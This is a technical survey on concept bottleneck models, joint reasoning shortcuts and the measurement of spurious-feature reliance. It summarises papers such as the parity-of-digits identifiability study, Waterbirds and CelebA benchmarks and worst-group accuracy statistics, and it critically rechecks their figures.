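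| Attributes | Known rule for combining potentials, every concept value possible under every attribute | The distribution of inputs at some unseen attributes | Leave out an observed combination, predict it from the others and compare |
| A trained network's activations | The concept is readable by a limited family of maps | None without further assumptions | Fix the family in advance, test on new combinations and repeat with random weights |

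## Identifying concepts when the label depends on them non-linearly

A concept bottleneck model is a network that first predicts concepts and then computes the label from those concepts alone. For a photograph of a bird, it might give "webbed feet" a probability of 90% and "hooked beak" 5%, then use these probabilities to predict the species. A user can read the concepts to see why the model chose a label, or correct a wrong concept and see whether the label changes. Both uses depend on the concepts meaning what their names suggest.

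Some developers train the first part of the network on concept labels, some take concept scores from a pretrained model such as CLIP, and some train the whole network on the final labels and name the concepts afterwards. The final step, which predicts the label from the concepts, is usually linear. If the true rule is not linear, this step has to be more flexible, and a network trained only on the final labels then has to learn both the concepts and the rule.

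### What a linear final step cannot represent

Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear step computes $w_1c_1+w_2c_2+b$ and answers "yes" when the result is positive, so it needs

$$w_1+b>0,\qquad w_2+b>0,\qquad b\le 0,\qquad w_1+w_2+b\le 0$$

The first two conditions add up to $w_1+w_2+2b>0$, and the last two add up to $w_1+w_2+2b\le 0$. No weights satisfy both.

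Counting can cause the same problem. A linear step can represent "at least two of these five objects are cubes" by giving each cube a weight of 1 and setting the threshold at 1.5. It can't represent "exactly two", because each object's weight is fixed, and the same object would have to raise the score when it is the second cube and lower it when it is the third.

Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, compared linear and non-linear final steps on the same concept scores. They used CLEVR-Hans, which has computer-generated scenes with classes such as "contains a small cube and a small metal sphere", and COCOLogic, which has photographs with classes defined by logical rules.

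| Data | Linear | Non-linear | Neural Concept Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans, 3 classes | 95.4% | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| CLEVR-Hans, 7 classes | 89.1% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| COCOLogic | 58.8% | 70.1% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.4% | 79.3% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet | 68.6% | 69.0% | 67.0% |

The non-linear step gained 11 points on COCOLogic but almost nothing on ImageNet, where the classes are kinds of objects and a weighted sum of attributes works well.

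The Neural Concept Verifier in the last column is also non-linear, but its final step receives only 12 or 32 concepts per image. One network selects concepts that support the correct label, a second selects concepts meant to mislead, and the final step learns to classify from the first selection without being misled by the second. On the three photograph collections, it used different concept scores from the other two models, so the selection procedure may not explain all of its lead there.

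A non-linear model can still rely on shortcuts. Turan and colleagues also trained models on scenes in which an irrelevant attribute, such as the colour grey, accompanied a class. With seven classes and no counterexamples in training, removing the shortcut from the test scenes reduced the non-linear model's accuracy from 98.1% to 90.7% and the linear model's from 90.4% to 85.3%. The non-linear model was more accurate with and without the shortcut, but its accuracy fell further. When 5% of the training scenes lacked the shortcut, the non-linear model lost 3.1 points and the linear model lost 4.0.

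### Two digits and the parity of their sum

In those comparisons, a pretrained network had already fixed the concepts. When a network learns the concepts and the rule that maps them to the label together, a wrong rule can compensate for wrong concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with pairs of handwritten digits, where the label is whether their sum is odd. The intended solution is to read both digits, add them and check the parity.

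Suppose the training set contains every (even, even), (odd, odd) and (odd, even) pair, but no (even, odd) pair. A model can then fit the labels perfectly by reading only whether each digit is even (0) or odd (1) and subtracting the second value from the first:

| Pair | Example | In training | Correct label | What the model computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (even, even) | 4 and 8 | yes | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
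| (odd, odd) | 3 and 7 | yes | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| (odd, even) | 3 and 8 | yes | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| (even, odd) | 8 and 3 | no | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1, wrong |

Both the concepts and the rule are wrong here, and correcting the rule would not correct the concepts. If we add the (even, odd) pairs to the training data, subtraction no longer fits the data, but the model can still detect only parities and output "odd" when they differ. It then labels every possible pair correctly, but its concepts are still useless to someone who wants the actual sum or who takes its "1" to mean the digit 1.

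### Defining and counting joint reasoning shortcuts

Let $g$ be the true concepts, $\alpha(g)$ the concepts the model extracts, $\beta$ the rule it applies to them, and $\beta^*$ the true rule. The model has the intended semantics if $\alpha$ only reorders the concepts and renames their values one to one, and $\beta$ undoes those changes before applying $\beta^*$. For example, a model that labels every 3 as "7" and every 7 as "3" can have the intended semantics if $\beta$ swaps them back.

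A joint reasoning shortcut is a pair $(\alpha,\beta)$ that fits the training labels as well as possible without having the intended semantics. If the developer supplies the true rule, only $\alpha$ can be wrong, and researchers call such a shortcut a reasoning shortcut. For example, a driving model given the traffic laws may confuse pedestrians with red lights because the car has to stop for both.

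Bortolotti and colleagues count the joint shortcuts of a task as

$$\sum_{(\alpha,\beta)}\mathbb 1\big\{\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta^*(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big\}\;-\;C$$

The sum is over all deterministic pairs, in which the same true concepts always get the same reading and the same reading always gets the same label. The indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the pair fits all the training labels and 0 otherwise. $C$ is the number of pairs with the intended semantics.

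For the digits 0 to 3, we can count the possible readings by hand if all pairs of digits occur in training and the model reads both images with the same network. If the developer supplies the rule, the model must either keep the parity of every digit or flip the parity of every digit. Each digit can then be read as either of two digits, which gives $2^4=16$ readings that keep parity and 16 that flip it, or 32 in total. The model can also report the two digits in reverse order, which doubles the number to 64, of which one is correct.

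If the model learns the rule, it can assign any names to the digits, as long as no even digit shares a name with an odd one. The rule is a table with 4 × 4 = 16 entries, one for each pair of names, and the training data determine only the entries that the model uses.

| Names used | Ways to assign them | Free entries in the rule table | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 × 4,096 = 49,152 |
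| 3 | 48 | 7 | 48 × 128 = 6,144 |
| 4 | 24 | 0 | 24 |

The total is 55,320, or 110,640 with the reverse order. Of these, 48 have the intended semantics, so 110,592 are joint shortcuts.

The hand count shows that these figures are for the four digits 0 to 3, although Bortolotti and colleagues report them, as "64" and "about 100 thousand", for digits 0 to 4. For all five digits, their detailed table gives about 370 shortcuts with the rule supplied and 116 million with the rule learned.

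The contrast exaggerates how much harder the problem becomes when the rule is learned, because most of the joint shortcuts differ only in table entries that the model never uses. If we count models that differ only in those entries as the same, 120 joint shortcuts remain for four digits, about twice the number when the rule is supplied. The ratio grows with the number of digits and is about 16 for eight digits.

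The count also leads to a quick check for other tasks. If replacing one value of a concept with another never changes the label in the training data, a model can merge the two values and still predict every training label correctly. For example, replacing a 3 with a 7 never changes the parity of a sum, so a model trained only on parity labels can treat the two digits as the same.

### When the labels identify both the concepts and the rule

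Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that fits the labels perfectly has the intended semantics. The theorem has three assumptions:

- **Each input determines its true concepts.** A smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9 violates this.
- **The true concepts determine the label.** Labelling mistakes violate this.
- **Hedging does not help.** If two readings lead to different labels, spreading probability over both must leave the final step less certain than committing to one. (The published definition also allows equal certainty, but the proof needs less.)

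The last assumption extends the result from deterministic models to networks that output probabilities. Suppose a network reads an image as "3" with probability 50% and "4" with probability 50%, and the other digit is a 2. A final step that averages over the readings gives each of the two resulting labels 50%, so it does not fit perfectly. Any final step that averages in this way satisfies the assumption. A linear layer that converts its scores to probabilities may not, unless its weights give the label a probability close to 1 for every definite reading.

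Predicting the sum instead of its parity meets the theorem's condition when the model reads the digits separately. If the model gave 3 and 4 the same name, it would have to give the same answer for 3 + 0 and 4 + 0. It therefore needs a different name for each digit, and the training data then determine the whole rule table.

In the experiments, a concept bottleneck model trained only on sums had F1 scores of 0.98 for labels, 0.99 for concepts and 1.00 for the rule. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Before scoring the concepts, the researchers matched the model's names to the digits in the most favourable way.

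That model's training included a small extra term that encouraged it to use all the concept values. Without the term, the label score was still 0.98, but the concept score was 0.74 and the rule score 0.37. The theorem requires a perfect fit, and this result shows that a very good fit is not enough. The theorems about linear last layers have the same weakness.

### Correct labels from wrong concepts

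On the parity task with all pairs in training, every model labelled well, and none learned the concepts:

| Model | Labels | Concepts | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, with the true rule supplied | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning with probabilistic logic | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Self-explainable neural network | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

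The 0.07 is what we would expect from a model that distinguishes digits only by parity. Such a model can assign only two names to the ten digits. At best, each name matches one digit with recall 1 and precision 1/5, giving an F1 score of 1/3. The other eight digits score zero, so the average over all ten is 0.067.

The self-explainable network did not merge digits but still scored only 0.49. This could happen, for example, if it classified some images of a 3 as "3" and others as "7", which never affects the parity. A network can therefore use all ten digit classes without using any of them consistently.

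The result was similar for three-dimensional scenes with logical class rules, where a concept bottleneck model scored 0.99 for labels, 0.19 for concepts and 0.01 for the rule.

Bortolotti and colleagues varied the supervision for the training set without (even, odd) pairs. Concept labels give the true digits for each image. Rule supervision feeds the true digits to the final step, together with the correct label.

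| Concept labels | Rule supervision | Label score, combinations seen in training | Label score, (even, odd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | Full | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Full | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Full | Full | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Every (even, odd) pair has an odd sum, so a score of 0.01 means the model called nearly all of them even. Concept labels teach the model to read digits, but no training image covers the 25 entries in the rule table for (even, odd) pairs. With both kinds of supervision, almost all the labels were correct, but the rule itself scored only 0.69 on these pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.27 between runs.

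The second row is surprising. If a model applied the true rule to definite readings and read both images with the same network, the three training combinations would force it to give even and odd digits names of opposite parity, so it would also label the fourth combination correctly. The trained model must have broken one of these conditions, possibly because rule supervision covers only definite digits, while the network passes probabilities to the final step.

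### The remedies and their results

Bortolotti and colleagues examined several remedies on the parity task. All the models already processed each digit separately, so they could not mix information between the two images.

| Remedy | Why it might help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | They fix the reading of the labelled digits | Concept and rule scores improved and merging decreased |
| Rule supervision | It fixes the rule, though not the reading | No clear gain |
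| Several tasks with the same concepts | A shortcut has to fit every task | Theoretical analysis only |
| Reconstruction | The model must rebuild the image from its concepts and some style variables, which is harder if it has merged digits | No gain in concept or rule scores |
| Entropy maximisation | It rewards the model for using all concept values equally often | No gain in concept or rule scores |
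| Contrastive learning | Altered copies of an image should get the same concepts, and different images different ones | Largely prevented merging, but concept and rule scores did not improve |
| The last three together | | The same as contrastive learning alone |

Training on several tasks is worth testing properly. In this example, training the model to predict the sum as well as the parity would remove every shortcut, because the sum task has none. In other problems, a suitable second task may be hard to find. Even a very informative set of tasks may only force the model to give each combination of concepts its own code. Two digits have 100 combinations, and these codes can mix the two digits unless the model processes each digit separately.

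Concept labels are the most reliable remedy in these results, but they don't determine the rule when two concepts always occur together. The training set therefore also needs examples in which one concept occurs without the other.

### Removing a spurious concept at test time

A concept bottleneck model seems simple to repair by finding the spurious concept and setting its contribution to zero. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, tested this with a linear and a non-linear final step. Both versions relied on about ten concepts per class. The non-linear step, built from decision trees, gives each concept its own curve and sums the curves.

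Fitting curves instead of straight lines should reduce dependence on irrelevant concepts, because a linear fit can use those concepts to imitate a bend. Suppose the score for "bed" should stay at 0 until the pillow score $p$ reaches 0.5 and then rise as $10(p-0.5)$. In a simulation of this case, a straight line in $p$ explained 80% of the variance. Now add an irrelevant concept $q$ that equals $1-2p$ while $p$ is below 0.5 and 0 afterwards. It adds no information beyond $p$, but $10p-5+5q$ reproduces the bent line exactly. With some noise in the data, adding $q$ raised the variance explained by the linear fit to 94%. The curves explained 99% and gave $q$ almost no weight.

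Bénard and colleagues then added decoy concepts to eight image collections. Each decoy was a noisy copy of a real concept's score with the highest values cut off. With five concepts per class, decoys made up 35–78% of the concepts selected by the linear step and 0–24% of those selected by the non-linear step.

For the removal test, they trained on photographs in which beds usually appeared with cats, and tested on beds with dogs. They then removed the concept "cat" without retraining:

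| Accuracy | Linear, before | Linear, after | Non-linear, before | Non-linear, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beds | 78% | 0% | 87% | 82% |
| All five classes | 90.6% | 76.4% | 91.2% | 91.2% |

Across six such changes in the accompanying object, average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 78.1% for the linear step and from 84.8% to 83.1% for the non-linear one. But accuracy fell by about six points for both when the training photographs showed tables with dogs and the test photographs showed tables with cats.

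The fall to zero does not prove Bénard and colleagues' conclusion that the linear step had relied entirely on the cat, because removing a concept also shifts the balance between classes. The concept scores measure how well an image matches a concept's name in a model such as CLIP, and they are seldom zero even when the concept is absent. On CIFAR-10, most lay between 11 and 19 on a scale of 100. Deleting a concept with a positive weight for "bed" can therefore lower the "bed" score in every photograph. The model could then choose another class even if the remaining concepts still distinguished beds well. Refitting the final step after the removal would show how much of the drop comes from this shift.

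Their Waterbirds test shows how much refitting matters. When they removed the background concepts without retraining, the non-linear model's accuracy on waterbirds on land fell from 34.9% to 11.7%. When they refitted the final step on bird concepts alone, it rose to 41.3%, and the linear model's rose from 22.1% to 35.2%. (For removal without retraining, they report that the linear model classified every bird on its usual background correctly and every other bird wrongly. They call this a trivial predictor, but it is the pattern of a classifier that uses only the background, so the figures are doubtful.)

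The more flexible step was safer in these tests, whereas a flexible rule made more shortcuts possible in the digit task. The difference is that CLIP had already fixed the concept scores, so the final step could not change what they measured. The curves are also less flexible than the non-linear steps of Turan and colleagues. If a concept is only ever present or absent, its curve has just two points, which a straight line fits equally well. A sum of such curves still cannot represent a label that means "exactly one of two concepts is present".

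### Concepts read from the wrong part of the image

Even with only bird concepts, both models misclassified most waterbirds on land, possibly because the score for a concept such as "duck-like body" also responds to water. Deleting the concept "lake" does not help if other concepts still respond to the lake.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested for this problem directly. A concept is local if a limited part of the input determines it, as the pixels of the tail determine "red tail". A model respects locality if it predicts the concept only from that part. They used three tests:

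1. **Leakage.** Keep the concept's own region fixed, change the other pixels in whatever way alters the prediction most, and record the largest change.
2. **Masking.** Cover the concept's own region, then cover another concept's region instead, and compare how much the prediction changes.
3. **Intervention.** Change the other concepts in the image to values that could occur in the data, and check whether the prediction changes.

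The leakage test used simple synthetic images of triangles and squares, with no correlation between the objects. In at least 40% of cases, altering irrelevant pixels could still change a concept prediction. Networks with more layers usually did worse. The test set no limit on the size of the pixel changes, so it measures vulnerability to extreme inputs more than behavior on ordinary images.

The masking test used real photographs. On the Caltech-UCSD birds dataset, covering the relevant body part changed the predictions about as much as covering an irrelevant one. On photographs of everyday objects, the difference was only about 5%. A black patch may change any prediction because it is unusual, but if a model predicts beak colour from the beak, covering the beak should change the prediction much more than covering another part.

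Using other parts of the image to predict a concept can be reasonable. A birdwatcher who recognises a mallard can infer the colour of its beak even when a reed hides it. The prediction may be right, but it is a guess based on the species and will fail for a bird with an unusual beak. It also makes the explanation circular, because the model infers the beak colour from the species while appearing to use the beak to identify the species.

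Raman and colleagues prove that correlated concepts make such guesses accurate. Suppose there are $s$ clues, each a value of some other concept that predicts the target concept with an error of at most $\alpha$. If each clue is present in at least a share $\beta$ of the images, some predictor that never looks at the target concept has an error of at most

$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

With four clues, each with an error of 5% and a share of one half, the bound is 0.05 + 0.0625, or about 11%. The second term is the probability that no clue is present. Its calculation assumes that the clues occur independently, because four clues that always occur together are no better than one.

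The theorem shows that an accurate predictor can ignore the concept's own region, so concept accuracy on ordinary test images is weak evidence of locality. Raman and colleagues present this result as the "impossibility of good concept predictors", but it does not show that training will find a predictor that ignores the region or that a better one is unattainable.

The intervention test suggests that varied training data help. In generated images with four objects, concept predictions were wrong up to 25% of the time when the training data covered half of the possible combinations of concepts. The errors disappeared when they covered about three quarters. More images of the same combinations would probably not have helped, because the models had already learned those combinations perfectly.

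Changes to the training method helped much less. Penalties on large weights, adversarial training and two methods designed for concept bottleneck models did not solve the problem. Removing small weights helped only in small networks with few concepts, and in larger ones accuracy fell before locality improved. When models got their concepts from a vision-language model, their outputs hardly changed under either kind of mask.

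Raman and colleagues suggest annotating where each concept appears and letting the model use only that region to predict it, but they did not test this. It would suit concepts such as "red tail" but not ones that depend on the whole image. The earlier results for linear probes fitted to object outlines also suggest that it could lower accuracy on ordinary photographs.

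## Measuring reliance on spurious features under distribution shift

A network can represent a concept well and still answer from a shortcut, so anyone who plans to rely on its answers also has to test its behaviour. This doesn't require interpreting the representation. The tester changes the relation between a suspected shortcut and the label, then measures how far accuracy falls:

1. **List the candidate shortcuts.** Ask how the data were collected, ask people who know the task, and search the model's last layer.
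2. **Build test data that break each one.** Every label should occur with every value of the feature. This can mean collecting rare combinations, replacing backgrounds, editing text or generating images.
3. **Measure accuracy in each group**, and report how many examples each group has.
4. **State which shifts the test covered**: which features varied, over which values, and which candidates remain untested.

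Suppose a model gets 98% right on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 40% on the rest. If the first group makes up 95% of the data, average accuracy is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 40 = 95.1%. The same model's average accuracy is 69% if the two groups are equally large and 42.9% if their sizes are reversed.

Each two-valued shortcut doubles the number of groups, so two labels and three such shortcuts give 16. Breaking one shortcut at a time takes fewer examples, but a model that relies on two shortcuts can still use the second when the first fails, so some groups should have all the shortcuts broken together.

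### Changes in proportions and changes in relations

The three averages above differ only in group proportions. If the distribution of examples within each group stays the same, accuracy on any mix of groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so its lowest possible value is the worst-group accuracy.

A change in a dataset's proportions does not always make a shortcut fail. If the number of Waterbirds images with land backgrounds doubles for both kinds of bird, land backgrounds become more common, but 98.4% of the birds on land are still landbirds. The shortcut fails only when the relation between background and label changes, as it does in the Waterbirds test set.

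Relations can also change within a group, for example when the scenery is new or the birds belong to species that look different. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, built a variant called Citybirds with urban and rural backgrounds. A model's accuracy on waterbirds in a forest does not determine its accuracy on waterbirds in a street, so worst-group accuracy on the old test set is no longer a lower limit on accuracy on the new data.

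### Finding candidates with a sparse last layer

A shortcut that the model uses should show up in the last layer's weights. But a ResNet-50 has 2,048 weights per class, too many to inspect. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, refitted the layer with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. For regression, with the $N$ representations as the rows of $X$, the objective is

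$$\min_{\beta,\beta_0}\ \frac{1}{2N}\|X\beta+\beta_0-y\|^2+\lambda\Big(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2+\alpha\|\beta\|_1\Big)$$

A larger $\lambda$ strengthens the penalty, and a larger $\alpha$ favours removing weights over shrinking them. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough to keep accuracy close to the original. The version studied reached 72.2%, compared with 74.0% for the original. People who saw five of a class's features, but not its name, correctly guessed which of three images the model would score highest 63% of the time, compared with 36% for the ordinary layer and 33% by chance.

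To find shortcuts, annotators looked at images from two classes that strongly activated the same feature. They described what the images had in common and said whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. Wong and colleagues then checked some of these patterns by editing images. Adding a chain-link fence made the model predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel".

Wong and colleagues' clearest result concerns a toxicity classifier that its developers had already trained not to treat mentions of religions or nationalities as toxic. Inspection suggested that it now treated them as evidence that a comment was harmless. When Wong and colleagues added the word "christianity" to toxic comments, the sparse model changed its prediction to "non-toxic" in 74.4% of cases. The original model did so for 62.2% of the same comments. The second figure matters more because the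 sparse model has a refitted last layer, which makes it a different classifier from the one in use.

### Comparing class weights with named concepts

BEE, a method from *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024), compares weights with words instead of using annotators. It needs a model such as CLIP, which represents text and images in the same space. $M(c)$ is the representation of a phrase $c$.

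1. Set each class's weights to the representation of its name, then train the last layer.
2. Caption the training images, extract phrases, and remove those related to any class.
3. Score each remaining phrase for each class $k$:

$$s_k(c)=w_k\cdot M(c)-\min_{k'}\,w_{k'}\cdot M(c)$$

4. Rank the phrases and keep those before the point where the scores level off.

If "lake" has a similarity of 0.30 with the waterbird weights and 0.10 with the landbird weights, it scores 0.20 for waterbird, the difference between the two, and 0 for landbird. On the Waterbirds dataset, the method found the spurious concepts "forest", "bamboo", "lake" and "boat". It doesn't need examples that contradict the shortcut, whereas methods that study a model's errors find nothing if every waterbird in the validation set is on water.

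On ImageNet, Păduraru and colleagues tested three of the phrases by generating 1,000 images for each prompt and checking them by hand:

| Animal and added concept | Animal recognised, alone → with concept | Absent class predicted instead |
|---|---|---|
| Peafowl with firemen | 100% → 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog with a man reading a newspaper | 47.5% → 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
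| Bernese mountain dog with shrimp and pasta | 99.8% → 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

The last column is the better evidence, because any second object can distract a classifier that must choose one label. For the Bernese mountain dog, the classifier assigned 52% of the images to classes other than the dog or the lobster. Testing pictures with an unrelated object next to the animal would show how much of the drop comes from ordinary distraction.

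The score uses the final weights, not their change during training, so a phrase can rank highly because CLIP already placed it near the class name. But the firemen also caused errors in networks trained without CLIP. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 30.1% of the peafowl next to firemen and a large vision transformer 55.9%, which suggests that the association comes from ImageNet.

Păduraru and colleagues also studied a classifier of notes on chest X-rays, where BEE linked "chest examination" to the label "no finding". The classifier gave that label even to a sentence saying that the chest examination had found signs of disease. This error is alarming, but its average effect was small. Adding the phrase to every note lowered the model's recall on notes with findings by 2.2%.

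BEE can identify only concepts that appear in the captions and pass the filter, and it detects only linear relations between these concepts and the classes.

### From correlation to reliance

A pattern can predict the label in the data without the model using it, so reliance on the pattern has to be tested. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this test for text. A language model generates patterns as short programs that return true or false, such as whether the second sentence contains a negation. The method keeps patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and the method measures how much the tested model's probability for the associated label falls.

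On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences relate, ten patterns passed the statistical stage. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a similar network with more pretraining, relied on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of "contradiction" by ten, yet neither network relied on it, so a strong correlation in the data is not enough to show reliance. In an audit, 94 of 100 edits kept the correct label. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effects are upper limits on the effect of each pattern.

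Agents can also rely to different degrees on spurious features that are equally correlated with the task in training. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained language-model agents on factual questions, which need web search, and mathematics problems, which need code. When a meaningless search-related tag accompanied the factual questions in training, adding it to mathematics problems raised unnecessary searches by 19.9 points on one test set and 39.2 on another. When a code-related tag accompanied the mathematics problems instead, adding it to factual questions had almost no effect on most of them, although the group imbalance was identical.

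### The common benchmarks and their defects

The counts below come from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025). The last column gives the share of training examples with the stated label for each value of the spurious feature.

| Benchmark | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest training group (size in training, at test) | Share with the label |
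|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 4,795 | Waterbirds on land (56, 642) | Waterbird: 85% on water, 2% on land |
| CelebA | Gender | 162,770 | Blond men (1,387, 180) | Blond: 24% of women, 2% of men |
| CivilComments | Mention of a demographic group | 269,038 | Toxic, no mention (12,731, 6,455) | Toxic: 16% with a mention, 8% without |
| MultiNLI | Negation in the second sentence | 206,175 | Entailment with negation (1,521, 886) | Contradiction: 76% with negation, 30% without |

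In CelebA, most women and most men are not blond, so a classifier that used only gender would never predict "blond". Low accuracy on blond men therefore reflects the rarity of blond hair as well as any use of gender. Comparing accuracy on blond men with accuracy on blond women separates these two causes better than comparing it with average accuracy. The same applies when the rare class is toxic comments.

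Each benchmark has other defects too:

- **Waterbirds** contains incorrect labels, which Hill and colleagues leave uncorrected in their experiments. If 3% of a group's labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 97% on it.
- **CelebA** records gender as one of two values, assigned by an outside annotator. Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should use it for benchmarking.
- **CivilComments** has two versions, one that merges all demographic groups into a single feature and one that keeps them apart. Ravuru and Srivastava compare their minimum over 16 groups with an earlier 70.1% that, by Hill and colleagues' account, used the merged version.
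- **MetaShift** asks whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, with indoor or outdoor scenery as the spurious feature. The version in *SAGE* (2026) has only about 1,000 training images, while Jiang and colleagues list the full collection at 12,868.

CivilComments is also part of WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts. Other WILDS datasets contain 203,029 wildlife photographs from camera traps and 539,502 customer reviews. Lynch and colleagues released Spawrious in 2023 to allow finer control of the spurious correlation. Like Waterbirds, it has an unbalanced training set.

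Benchmarks also disagree about which methods work. Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 methods and found that the best one on Waterbirds was second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. To explain this they measured how much of each benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{worst-group labels}\mid\text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels}\mid\text{standard model})}$$

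The reweighted model is trained with more weight on rare groups. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but only 0.18 for MetaShift, where reweighting hardly helps. Bell and colleagues advise choosing the method that performs best on the benchmark whose $K$ is closest to that of one's own data. Choosing this way, rather than using the method with the best average over all benchmarks, raised worst-group accuracy in six of eight cases, by at most 2.2 points, and lowered it in two.

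They also reject MultiNLI, because its ranking of methods does not agree more closely with those of benchmarks that have a similar $K$. This conclusion is shaky, since they note that $K$ cannot be compared between image and text models, and there was only one other text benchmark to compare with MultiNLI.

### The precision of worst-group accuracy

If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent test examples right, the standard error of its accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 100 examples at 90%, this is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/100}=0.03$, or 3 points, so the true accuracy could easily be 85% or 95%. For the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set, it is 2.2 points at the same accuracy, and a two-point lead of one model over another is fewer than four photographs. These figures leave out the variation between training runs, which can be larger.

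Measured worst-group accuracy is biased downward because it is the minimum of several noisy estimates. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of four groups, with 100 test examples per group. With approximately normal errors, the lowest of the four measured accuracies is on average 1.03 standard errors below the true value, or 86.9%. With 16 groups, it is 1.77 standard errors below, or 84.7%. Larger groups reduce the bias but don't remove it. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses a coloured-digit benchmark with 25 groups and 10,000 test images. If each group had 400 images and a true accuracy of 90%, the expected minimum would be about 87%.

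The bias nearly disappears when one group is much worse than the rest, because the same group then comes last every time. It therefore penalizes models most when they do equally well on all groups, as they should after a successful repair. A simple remedy is to identify the worst group on validation data and report its test accuracy alongside that of every other group.

### How model selection flatters a method

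Researchers usually try several settings for a training method and keep the model that does best on validation data. Suppose one setting gives the model from the first example, with 98% accuracy on the majority and 40% on the rest, while another gives 94% and 80%. Their average accuracies are 95.1% and 93.3%, so researchers would keep the first model if they chose by average accuracy and the second if they chose by worst-group accuracy. They need group labels in the validation data to calculate worst-group accuracy, so the same method gets a worst-group score of 80% with those labels and 40% without them.

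A method described as needing no group labels in training can thus get much of its score from group labels in validation. Comparing it with standard training is fair only if models are selected the same way for both. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) and *SAGE* both indicate in their results which methods use group labels and from which part of the data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tuned models by ordinary validation accuracy, without group labels, and found strong reliance on shortcuts and low minority accuracy. Many of those models had memorised the minority examples in the training set and classified them perfectly.

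Model selection is even easier on Waterbirds because its validation set, unlike its training set, has half of each bird type on each background. Relying on the background therefore lowers even ordinary accuracy on the validation set. A developer whose data all come from one source would not have a validation set balanced this way.

The winning validation score is also too high. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men, so an accuracy of 90% on that group has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the sampling errors of 20 equally good settings were independent, the best-scoring one would appear about 4 points better than it is. The real inflation is smaller because every model is evaluated on the same photographs, so their errors are correlated. Evaluating the chosen model on a separate test set avoids this inflation.

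### Tests for current language and multimodal models

Developers of large pretrained models can't easily control which correlations their training data contain, so recent tests change the input instead. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all nouns from MultiNLI sentence pairs and measured how much above-chance accuracy remained:

$$R=100\cdot\frac{\text{accuracy after}-\text{chance}}{\text{accuracy before}-\text{chance}}$$

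A fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% with three possible answers gives $R=65$. The models that answered directly, including Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, kept 36–72% on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, for which annotators wrote second sentences meant to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI.

The models might have memorised MultiNLI, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested new items based on text written after 1 September 2026. With nouns removed, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy on 168 items in MultiNLI's style (50–75%) than on 148 items without its usual cues (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes words such as "not" and "never", the order reversed in every model tested. The cues therefore still help current models. But a model given only part of a sentence has to use the words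 that remain, so the result doesn't show that it depends on the cues when the sentence is complete. The models scored 93–98% on intact items without the cues.

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 spurious correlations that affect models answering questions about images, such as the correlation between umbrellas and rain, which can lead a model to infer rain from an umbrella on a sunny day. They began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and used GPT-4o and then human reviewers to pick out 194 errors that a spurious feature might explain. For each error, they generated ten images with the feature and ten without, and kept the question if at least one of three models did 30 points worse on the images with the feature.

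Fifteen models from early 2025 or before, all since superseded, scored 15–38% on the original images, below the 41% expected from guessing. These scores are low partly because the questions were chosen from those GPT-4o had got wrong. OpenAI's o3, which was not used to select the questions, scored 50.0% on the generated images with the feature and 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The ordinary questions may also be easier, so the spurious features may not account for the whole 35-point gap.

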